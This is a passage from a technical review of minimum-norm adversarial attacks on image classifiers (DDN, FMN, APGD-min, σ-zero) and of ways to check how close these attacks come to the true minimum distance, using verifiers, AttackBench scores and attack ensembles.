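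### DDN changes the radius after each step

DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) uses the surrogate's gradient to choose the direction of the perturbation and the predicted label to choose its length. Each step of the untargeted attack works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the true class's cross-entropy at the current image.
2. Rescale the gradient to length α and add it to the perturbation.
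3. If the current image was misclassified, multiply the radius ε by 0.95. Otherwise, multiply it by 1.05.
4. Rescale the new perturbation to length ε, then clip the pixels to the valid range.

The radius starts at 1, and α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. The attack returns the closest misclassified image it has found.

In the toy case, the original input is classified correctly, so the first step increases the radius to 1.05, which gives a misclassified point. The radius then shrinks by 5% per step, reaching 0.417 at step 19 and 0.396 at step 20. That last point is just inside the boundary, so the next step increases the radius to 0.416. From then on, each pair of one decrease and one increase multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so successive crossings get slightly closer to the boundary. By step 51, the attack has found a perturbation of length 0.401 that causes misclassification.

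In the previous example, the direction was right from the start, but on a curved boundary it has to change. Suppose DDN has reached the boundary of the curved example at (0.28, 0.55), with a perturbation of length 0.62. A step of 0.1 along the normalised gradient, followed by rescaling to the same length, gives (0.33, 0.52). The margin there is −0.13, so the attack can shorten the perturbation. At the closest boundary point, the gradient and the perturbation lie along the same line, so the step no longer changes the perturbation's direction.

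In a penalty attack, c has to balance the size term's gradient against the surrogate's gradient, whose length varies with the image, the model and the scale of the logits. DDN needs no c because it controls the perturbation's size with a radius instead of a size term's gradient, and divides the surrogate's gradient by its own length. α alone therefore determines the step length, in the same unit as the perturbation.

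Normalising also helps when saturation makes the gradient tiny. In the rescaled toy case, the gradient of the true class's cross-entropy has length about 0.0000001 at the original input, and dividing the gradient by that length recovers the correct direction, (0.6, 0.8). Normalising can't recover the direction if the computer has already rounded the gradient to zero.

The main experiment compared DDN with Carlini and Wagner's full search on 1,000 images per dataset. These are the mean l2 distances for untargeted attacks:

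| Dataset | Carlini and Wagner, full search | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 1.456 | 1.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

On ImageNet, DDN with 100 steps took about 10 minutes for all 1,000 images, compared with 35 hours for the full search, but it found no adversarial example for 0.4% of the images. With 300 steps, it found one for every image. DDN used the same settings on all three datasets.

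DeepFool had a smaller median distance than DDN on ImageNet, 0.27 against 0.32, but DDN was probably solving a harder problem. DDN rounded every image to 256 levels per colour channel at each step, and the paper mentions rounding only for DDN. An ImageNet input here has 268,203 values, so a perturbation of length 0.32 spread evenly over them would change each by about 0.0006. This is less than half a level, so rounding would remove the whole perturbation.

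### FMN extends the idea to other norms

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues also alternates between changing the radius and changing the perturbation. It starts with a radius of 0 and makes both changes in each step.

1. Update the radius. Before the first success, set it to the current perturbation's size plus the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. After a success has occurred, shrink it by a fraction γ if the current image is misclassified and grow it by γ otherwise. When shrinking, never leave it larger than the best perturbation so far.
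2. Update the perturbation. Move a distance α along the normalised gradient that lowers the margin, project onto the ball of the current radius, and clip the pixels.

FMN uses DeepFool's distance formula to make its initial estimate of the radius. In the toy case, the formula immediately gives 2/5 = 0.4, which DDN needed about 20 steps to reach. In the flat example, it would give 2.2, as DeepFool does, but FMN can then shrink the radius and continue the search. Both γ and α decrease during the run, which reduces the swings around the boundary.

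FMN projects the perturbation onto the ball, whereas DDN rescales it, so in FMN a perturbation already inside the ball keeps its size. Pintor and colleagues say that constant rescaling stops an attack from exploring properly in norms other than l2, especially l0 and l1. FMN also uses the margin instead of cross-entropy as its loss, which makes it less vulnerable to saturation. The attack can also start from an image of another class, in which case it first takes ten bisection steps towards the original to find a point near the boundary.

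They compared the attacks on 1,000 images per dataset with about 1,000 forward passes per run. The table shows median l2 distances when each attack uses one configuration for all the images:

| Model | FAB | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.54 | 1.63 | 1.47 | 1.61 |
| MNIST, l∞-trained | 1.59 | 5.15 | 2.01 | 1.42 |
| MNIST, l2-trained | 2.81 | 3.71 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
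| MNIST, certified training | 16.30 | none | 1.15 | 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞-trained | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞-trained with extra data | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, l2-trained | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

DDN and FMN perform similarly on most models, and neither is consistently better. The attacks differ most on the model with certified training. Pintor and colleagues suggest that flat regions and noisy gradients interfere with FMN's first steps on this model. Flat regions would also explain FAB's result, since FAB relies on the linear approximation throughout.

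FMN has a clearer advantage in l1. With the best run chosen for each image, its median perturbation norm on the l∞-trained CIFAR-10 model was 3.04, compared with 4.79 for FAB. With one configuration for all images, the medians on the l∞-trained MNIST model were 4.18 for FMN and 225.7 for FAB.

Choosing the best run for each image improved FMN's l2 results, although Pintor and colleagues present it as robust to its settings. On the ordinary MNIST model, its median perturbation fell from 1.61 to 1.41, while DDN's barely changed, from 1.47 to 1.46. On the model with certified training, FMN's median fell from 1.56 to 0.94 and DDN's from 1.15 to 0.79. FMN's runs also differed in their starting points, so not all of its improvement came from the settings. Several runs are still worthwhile against a defended model if the attacker has the compute.

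### APGD-min

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues applied the same idea to APGD, the fixed-budget attack with automatic step sizes. Their version, APGD-min, estimates the first radius from the margin and its gradient, as FMN does. It then shrinks the radius towards the norm of the best perturbation after a success and expands it otherwise, by amounts that decrease during the run. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At checkpoints, the attack can halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example.

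In l2 and l∞, the rest of APGD stays the same. The l1 version moves only some coordinates in each step, doesn't use momentum, and projects exactly onto the part of the l1 ball that lies inside the box.

The evidence for APGD-min comes from attack ensembles, so it doesn't show how well the attack performs alone. For each norm, the selection procedure described earlier divided 12,000 queries per image among the available attacks, based on results for 17 defended models. It gave APGD-min 9,000 queries in l1, 7,500 in l∞ and 2,900 in l2. In l1 and l∞, the attack therefore found many perturbations that the others missed. It contributed less in l2, where the primal-dual attack received about half the queries.

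### Searching over the radius instead of the weight

Like the search over c, the search over a fixed-budget attack's radius (described in the first section) repeats a complete attack to find one number.

For an ideal fixed-budget attack, success is monotone in the radius, because a larger ball contains every misclassified image that a smaller one does. Success is also monotone in c for exact minimisers of the penalised objective, so monotonicity alone is no reason to prefer the radius to c.

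The advantage of searching over the radius is that it is the quantity the attacker wants. In the toy case, ten runs narrowed it to between 0.398 and 0.401, and the width of that interval gives the precision of the answer. The distance to the boundary can't be read from the bracket on c, which ran from 0.156 to 0.170. The radius also has an upper limit, because two MNIST images can differ by at most 28 in l2 and 1 in l∞. The weight c has no such limit, and rescaling the logits changes which weights work but leaves the radii unchanged.

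Real attacks can break monotonicity in either search. If a fixed-budget attack fails at 0.5 although a solution exists at 0.4, bisection raises its lower limit to 0.5 and never tries a smaller radius. More random starts make such failures less likely. The attacker can also bisect along the line from any successful result back to the original image, which needs only forward passes and may find a perturbation much smaller than the radius being tested.

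The main disadvantage is the number of runs. The timing experiment for MarginAttack allows a rough comparison. One run of projected gradient descent took 0.87 seconds per batch on MNIST, 33 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on ImageNet. Ten such runs would take longer than one MarginAttack run on all three datasets, but on ImageNet five would take slightly less. (The gradient descent runs used l∞ and MarginAttack used l2, but the paper reports similar times for its l∞ version.)

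MarginAttack and FMN matched or beat projected gradient descent in these tests, even though they don't use a fixed radius. At four l∞ budgets on each of the three datasets, MarginAttack succeeded on 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points more images than projected gradient descent. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with projected gradient descent on two ImageNet models, using one budget for each of l1, l2 and l∞. FMN had the higher success rate in five of the six comparisons and the same rate in the sixth. With an l1 budget of 1, it succeeded on 38.4% of images on one model, compared with 31.4% for projected gradient descent.

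### A smooth stand-in for the l0 norm

Because the l0 norm has no useful gradient, FMN relies on its projection to limit the number of changes. *σ-zero* (2024) instead approximates the norm by

Σᵢ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), with σ > 0.

An unchanged coordinate contributes 0, and a change much larger than √σ contributes almost 1. With σ = 0.001, the function is 1.97 for the toy perturbation (0.24, 0.32), close to its l0 norm of 2, and 0.996 for (0, 0.5). A larger σ makes the function smoother, but it then approximates the l0 norm less closely. With σ = 0.1, the two values fall to 0.87 and 0.71.

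Gradient descent on this function pushes small changes back towards zero and leaves large ones almost alone, so the perturbation becomes sparse. With σ = 0.001, the slope is about 20 at a change of 0.018 but only 0.06 at 0.32. The attack lowers a misclassification loss until it finds an adversarial example, then lowers the approximate norm, and returns to the loss if the label changes back.

In the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues, σ-zero received 3,200 of the 4,000 queries in the smallest l0 ensemble and 8,500 of the 12,000 in the largest. PDPGD received most of the rest, and FMN only a few hundred.

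### The settings that remain

None of these attacks requires a search over c, but each has other settings:

| Attack | Settings | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | overshoot | 2% |
| FAB | largest α; backward step; extra movement past the boundary; restarts | α up to 0.05 or 0.1; 10% back |
| MarginAttack | sizes of both moves; rate at which projection steps shrink; restarts | last 20 moves are restoration only |
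| DDN | first radius; radius change; step size | 1; 5%; 1 falling to 0.01 |
| FMN | radius change; step size | 5% or 30%, falling to 0.01%; 1 to 10 in l0, l1 and l2, 10 to 1,000 in l∞, falling to 0.00001 |
| APGD-min | surrogate; restarts | cross-entropy or DLR; up to 5 restarts |
| Radius search | first radius; number of runs; the fixed-budget attack's own settings | 1 in l2; ten runs |
| σ-zero | σ | smaller values are closer to the true count |

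Some of these settings depend on the number of steps. DDN's 5% comes from requiring the radius to fall from 1 to below 3/510 within 100 steps, so that the attack can find a one-level change in a single pixel. With 20 steps, the radius could not fall below 0.36, which is more than twice the typical distance on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model. A shorter DDN run should therefore start with a smaller radius or change it faster.

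## Checking how close an attack comes to the true minimum

The distance an attack returns is an upper bound on the true minimum, and the attack's output doesn't show how loose that bound is. A large distance can mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor. To tell which, an evaluator has to compare the distance with a reference value. On small networks, this can be the exact minimum, which verification software can find. On larger networks, it is usually the shortest perturbation found by a large collection of attacks, which is still only an upper bound.

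### Exact minimum distances on small networks

A verifier determines whether any misclassified image lies within distance ε of a given image. Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, turns the network's weights and the image into a system of constraints, then either finds a misclassified image that satisfies them or proves that none exists. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, explains how to get the minimum distance from this. The attacker keeps reducing ε until the verifier proves that no misclassified image lies within ε of the original. The distance to the last misclassified image found then exceeds the minimum by at most the final reduction in ε. In the toy case, if the verifier finds a misclassified point at 0.41 and proves that there is none within 0.39, that point is at most about 5% farther away than the closest one.

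Searching over radii with a fixed-budget attack is similar to searching with a verifier, but when the attack fails at some radius, it may have missed an adversarial example there. The verifier's proof makes the lower limit reliable, but it takes a lot of computation. Each ReLU has two linear pieces, so a network with n ReLUs can combine them in up to 2ⁿ ways, or about a million for n = 20. Verifiers can rule out many combinations without checking each one, but the Reluplex method is still slow and unsuitable for large networks, according to the review. Later verifiers are more efficient.

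Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used this method to test Carlini and Wagner's attack on a small network. Slides on the paper describe the attack's results as "very close to minimally-distorted". Carlini and colleagues also tested adversarial training this way, and found that it raised the minimum distance by a factor of 4.2. A weak attack can't explain that increase, because the distances measured this way don't depend on an attack.

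Carlini and Wagner's attack may not do as well elsewhere. On the larger adversarially trained MNIST network discussed earlier, its full search overestimated the mean distance by at least 23%. The images with exact distances may also be unrepresentative, since they include only those on which the verifier, Reluplex, finished. According to the slides, it finished significantly more often after adversarial training, for unknown reasons.

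*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) makes a broader comparison between a pool of strong attacks and a later verifier, MIPVerify, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The pool's distances correlated strongly and linearly with the exact ones for every dataset, architecture and training method tested. The paper suggests using a fitted line to correct the attacks' overestimates.

An attack's distances can correlate with the true distances without being close to them. For example, an attack that always returned twice the true distance would correlate perfectly and still make every model look twice as robust as it is. The correction is useful for estimating an average, but a corrected distance is no longer an upper bound, and a line fitted on networks small enough to verify may not fit larger ones. The paper also conjectures that giving the attacks more computation doesn't necessarily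 make their distances better predictors, but says this needs further tests.

The public dataset UG100 contains all the adversarial examples from this work, exact and approximate. Someone with a new attack can run it on the same networks and compare its distances with the true minimum, without running a verifier.

### AttackBench and the best distance per image

For larger networks, AttackBench replaces the exact minimum with the shortest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks against five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The implementations came from six software libraries and the original authors' code, and nearly all the settings were the defaults.

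AttackBench wraps the model in code that counts forward and backward passes to enforce a limit of 2,000 queries per image. After the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can't make further progress. The wrapper also stores the closest misclassified image passed to the model, regardless of what the attack returns.

The optimality score compares the area under an attack's robustness-perturbation curve with the area under the curve for the best distances:

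optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*).

Here ρ₀ is the model's accuracy without any perturbation, ε₀ is the largest of the best distances, and A and A* are the two areas between 0 and ε₀. (The paper prints the accuracy at ε₀ in place of ρ₀, but that is zero for the best curve. Scionis and colleagues print the version given here.)

There is an easier way to calculate the score. For every correctly classified image, take the amount by which the attack's distance falls short of ε₀, or zero if it doesn't. Add these up, then divide by the same sum for the best distances. Suppose two attacks, A and B, return the following distances for four images, so that ε₀ = 1:

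| Image | A | B | Best | 1 − A | 1 − B | 1 − best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Attack A scores 1.9/2.0, or 95%, and attack B scores 90%, even though A's distances are 15% too long on average and B's only 10%. A's poor result on the fourth image doesn't affect its score, because that image sets ε₀.

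A single very robust image can also change the ranking. If both attacks return 5.0 for a fifth image, ε₀ becomes 5, and the scores rise to 98.3% for A and 98.9% for B. A score of 95% therefore doesn't mean that the perturbations are 5% too long, and small differences between high scores mean little.

### How penalty attacks score

The table gives optimality scores on CIFAR-10, in percent, averaged over the five models. The figures with a decimal are published averages. The rest are averages of the published scores for each model, using the attack's best implementation.

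| Norm | Attacks with a penalty weight | Attacks without one |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | PDPGD 39.3 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3 |
| l1 | PDPGD 93.2, EAD 72, ALMA 70 | APGD 90.9, FMN 90 |
| l2 | PDGD 91.7, Carlini and Wagner 82, ALMA 76 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9, FMN 90.8, DeepFool 41 |
| l∞ | PDPGD 90.8, Carlini and Wagner 62.5 | APGD 97.5, FMN 90, DeepFool 46.8 |

APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so Cinà and colleagues ran it with the radius search described in the first section. It still ranks at or near the top for the l1, l2 and l∞ norms.

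Attacks that use a penalty weight can still score well. PDPGD leads in l1, and PDGD is about a point behind the leaders in l2. Both adjust the weight during the run. EAD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which restart for each new weight, score lower. But to fit Carlini and Wagner's attack into 2,000 queries, the benchmark cut both its weight search and its steps. This allows about 1,000 steps in total, while the full search allows up to 90,000. Its scores therefore can't show how close the full search would come to the true minimum.

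Even at this budget, how far an attack falls short depends heavily on the model. In the l2 norm, the best implementation of Carlini and Wagner's attack scores 96.0% on the undefended network, and DDN scores 98.0%. On a model with a certified defence, Carlini and Wagner's attack scores 58% and DDN scores 89%.

The average of 62.5% in l∞ is harder to interpret. It is for the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which succeeded on 86.2% of images overall but on only 63.4% for a model that obfuscates its gradients. The version in the AdvLib library has almost the same average score, 63%, but succeeded on about 99% of images. It scored 94.9% on one model and 0.6% on another. It succeeded on every image for the second model, so nearly all of its perturbations there must have been about as long as ε₀ or longer.

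ALMA's averages are just as misleading. In l2, it ranks at or near the top on the undefended model and on one adversarially trained with extra data, scoring above 98% on both, but it scores 37.6% on the model with obfuscated gradients.

Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all of the best attacks normalise the gradient or use a linear projection of it, and that none of the attacks in first place keeps a fixed step size. This fits the reasoning behind DDN, but the attacks differ in many other ways, and the benchmark doesn't test these features separately.

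### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

Since no attack comes closest on every model, an evaluator can run several and keep the shortest perturbation for each image. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a study of how to divide a fixed number of queries among the attacks. They used 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model. They chose the allocation using 17 of the models and tested it on the other 13.

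The selection procedure measures each improvement by average optimality and allows up to 1,000 queries per run. The attacks can also restart from random points or target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. The procedure recorded ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each extending the previous one. Average optimality on the held-out models stayed within 0.4 points of that on the training models, so the allocation doesn't seem to depend on which models were used to choose it.

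The comparison was with AutoAttack, the ensemble behind RobustBench's rankings. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with FAB and an attack called Square, and it tests one perturbation size at a time. These are the results on the 13 held-out models at 12,000 queries:

| Norm | Optimality at least as high as AutoAttack's | Measured accuracy no higher than AutoAttack's | Mean difference in measured accuracy |
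|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 models | 10 models | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 12 models | 13 models | 1.5 points lower |
| l∞ | 10 models | 5 models | 0.2 points higher |

The accuracies are at RobustBench-style reference perturbation sizes, and a lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The largest difference was for an ImageNet model under l2 attacks. Its accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, so a standard evaluation had overstated its robustness by nearly five points.

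The optimality comparison requires AutoAttack's whole curve, which Scionis and colleagues estimated by running it at ten perturbation sizes and joining the results with straight lines. Where the true curve bends below those lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Some of the l∞ margins are less than a tenth of a point, so this error could have decided a few cases. The accuracy comparison doesn't have this problem, but AutoAttack and the ensemble used different numbers of queries. On the ImageNet model above, AutoAttack used about 2,200 queries per image. The ensemble already lowered accuracy to 16.8% with a limit of 4,000, so most of that gain did not require the largest budget.

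For the l2 norm, the 12,000-query ensemble allocates 6,100 queries to PDGD and 3,000 to ALMA. Both attacks adjust a penalty weight during the run, so attacks of this kind receive about three quarters of the queries. With a budget of 4,000 queries, their share is 60%.

DDN gets no queries in any of the l2 ensembles, even though it shares first place in AttackBench's l2 ranking on CIFAR-10. The selection counts only what an attack adds to the others, so an attack that comes a close second on every image can have an excellent score and still add nothing. DDN also had no random restarts in this pool, which gave it fewer chances to improve on the other attacks' results.

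The pool included neither EAD nor Carlini and Wagner's attack, which keeps its weight fixed during each run. The allocation therefore gives no evidence about whether either would have added anything.

Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting weak defences early, using the ensemble that needs the fewest queries. More queries can't raise a defence's curve, so if a new defence's curve at 4,000 queries lies below an established defence's curve at 12,000, they conclude that the new defence is less robust at every perturbation size. This would follow if the established defence's curve were exact, but that curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it. The rule is a sensible way to decide where to use queries, but it can't prove which defence has the larger true distances.

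### A restriction that raised the success rate

Comparing an attack with a restricted version of itself can expose a weakness without any outside reference. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) added a cap on how much any single coordinate could change to three fixed-budget and minimum-norm ℓ1 attacks. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect attack could never succeed more often with the cap than without it.

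With an l1 budget of 20, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of 800 images against ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier. With an added cap of 32/255 per coordinate, it succeeded on 78.75%. The capped solutions also satisfied the original l1 budget, so the uncapped run had missed solutions for at least 15% of the images. The capped runs used a different projection routine, which may explain part of the improvement.

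A similar gap appeared on another ImageNet model, ResNet-50, and shrank with more runs. On 700 images, one run of APGD succeeded on 88.7% without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 64/255. After five runs, the rates were 92.4% and 94.4%. Shirian and colleagues attribute the gap to limited computation, and its narrowing supports this.

An attacker can test a minimum-norm attack the same way, by adding a restriction, such as a cap on each pixel, and comparing the distances image by image. If the restricted attack often finds shorter perturbations, the unrestricted one was not close to the minimum. The shorter perturbations are also valid for the original problem, so the attacker should keep them.

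### Checking a set of results

The first check is whether the attack succeeds on practically every image when the perturbation can be any size. In AttackBench's l2 tests on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the Torchattacks version of APGD succeeded on 5.2% of images, with one forward pass and no backward passes. Without a gradient, it can only have counted images the model already got wrong. That run used batches of 128 images, but when Cinà and colleagues ran attacks one image at a time in l∞, this version did about as well as the others, with 100% success. The published optimality score for the failed run is 66.2%, but the formula gives zero, so it is safer to ignore the scores of implementations that rarely succeed.

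A high success rate rules out only the worst failures. Foolbox's l2 version of FMN succeeded on every image for four of the five CIFAR-10 models and on 93.8% for the fifth, but its average optimality was 54%, compared with 89% for the original code. Foolbox's l0 version could also crash during the projection. So it is worth comparing a library's version of an attack with the original on a few images before using the library's version to judge a model.

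The next check is whether the code returns the best perturbation it found. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues showed in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022) that some implementations return the last one instead. In the earlier toy run with a penalty weight of 10, stopping at the wrong moment would then make the result 12 times too long. AttackBench avoids this by storing the best perturbation itself, so its scores can be better than those a user would get from the same code.

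Rounding can also lengthen the perturbation. AdvLib has a second version of DDN marked "NQ", presumably for "no quantisation". On one CIFAR-10 model, it scored 98.0% in l2, while the standard version scored 82.4%. Evaluators comparing attacks should round either all the images or none.

If a run is still making progress when it ends, it needs more steps. If it has settled at a local minimum, more steps won't help, and the attacker has to start somewhere else. To tell which problem is present, the attacker can double the steps on a sample of images, separately add several random starts, and see which change shortens the perturbations.

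Restarts can make an attack's results worse if they use up the queries that each run needs. ART's version of APGD makes five random starts by default, while the original and AdvLib versions make one. Under AttackBench's query limit, ART's version used so many queries at each radius that it ran out before it could test smaller ones. Its l1 score on CIFAR-10 was about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original. In tests without such a shared limit, Shirian and colleagues raised APGD's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 95.6% to 98.1% by using five starts instead of one. Giving FMN 500 steps instead of 100 raised its rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

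Running the attack again with a second surrogate loss is another check that takes little compute. AttackBench gives an example, though it is hard to interpret. On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of APGD, which uses the DLR loss by default, scored 95.9% in l2 and 97.0% in l∞, while the original code, which used cross-entropy, scored 36.2% and 39.1%.

Cinà and colleagues mention the difference in losses, but their comparison doesn't isolate it as the cause. On CIFAR-10, the same two versions differ by only about two points on average in l2. Mura and colleagues even found cross-entropy to be the stronger loss on ImageNet. AdvLib is also the only library in the benchmark that lets the radius differ from image to image, which could matter a great deal in a radius search. Measuring how much the loss contributes would require running both losses in the same code.

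The evaluator should also compare attacks that work in different ways, image by image. On ViT-B/16, the three uncapped l1 attacks succeeded on 63.5%, 71.1% and 76.0% of images at the same budget. This spread alone showed that APGD's result was poor. If combining two attacks shortens many of the perturbations, neither attack is close to the minimum by itself.

Agreement between attacks is less informative when they share a weakness. On the CIFAR-10 model with obfuscated gradients, the best versions of FAB and DeepFool succeeded on more than 90% of images but scored less than 2% in l2. APGD scored 95.8% on the same model. FAB and DeepFool both rely on a linear approximation of the network, so an evaluator running only these two could easily have mistaken their long perturbations for robustness. A useful comparison would therefore include an attack that adjusts a penalty weight, one that changes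 the radius, and one that uses a different loss, with exact verification on a few images if the network is small enough.
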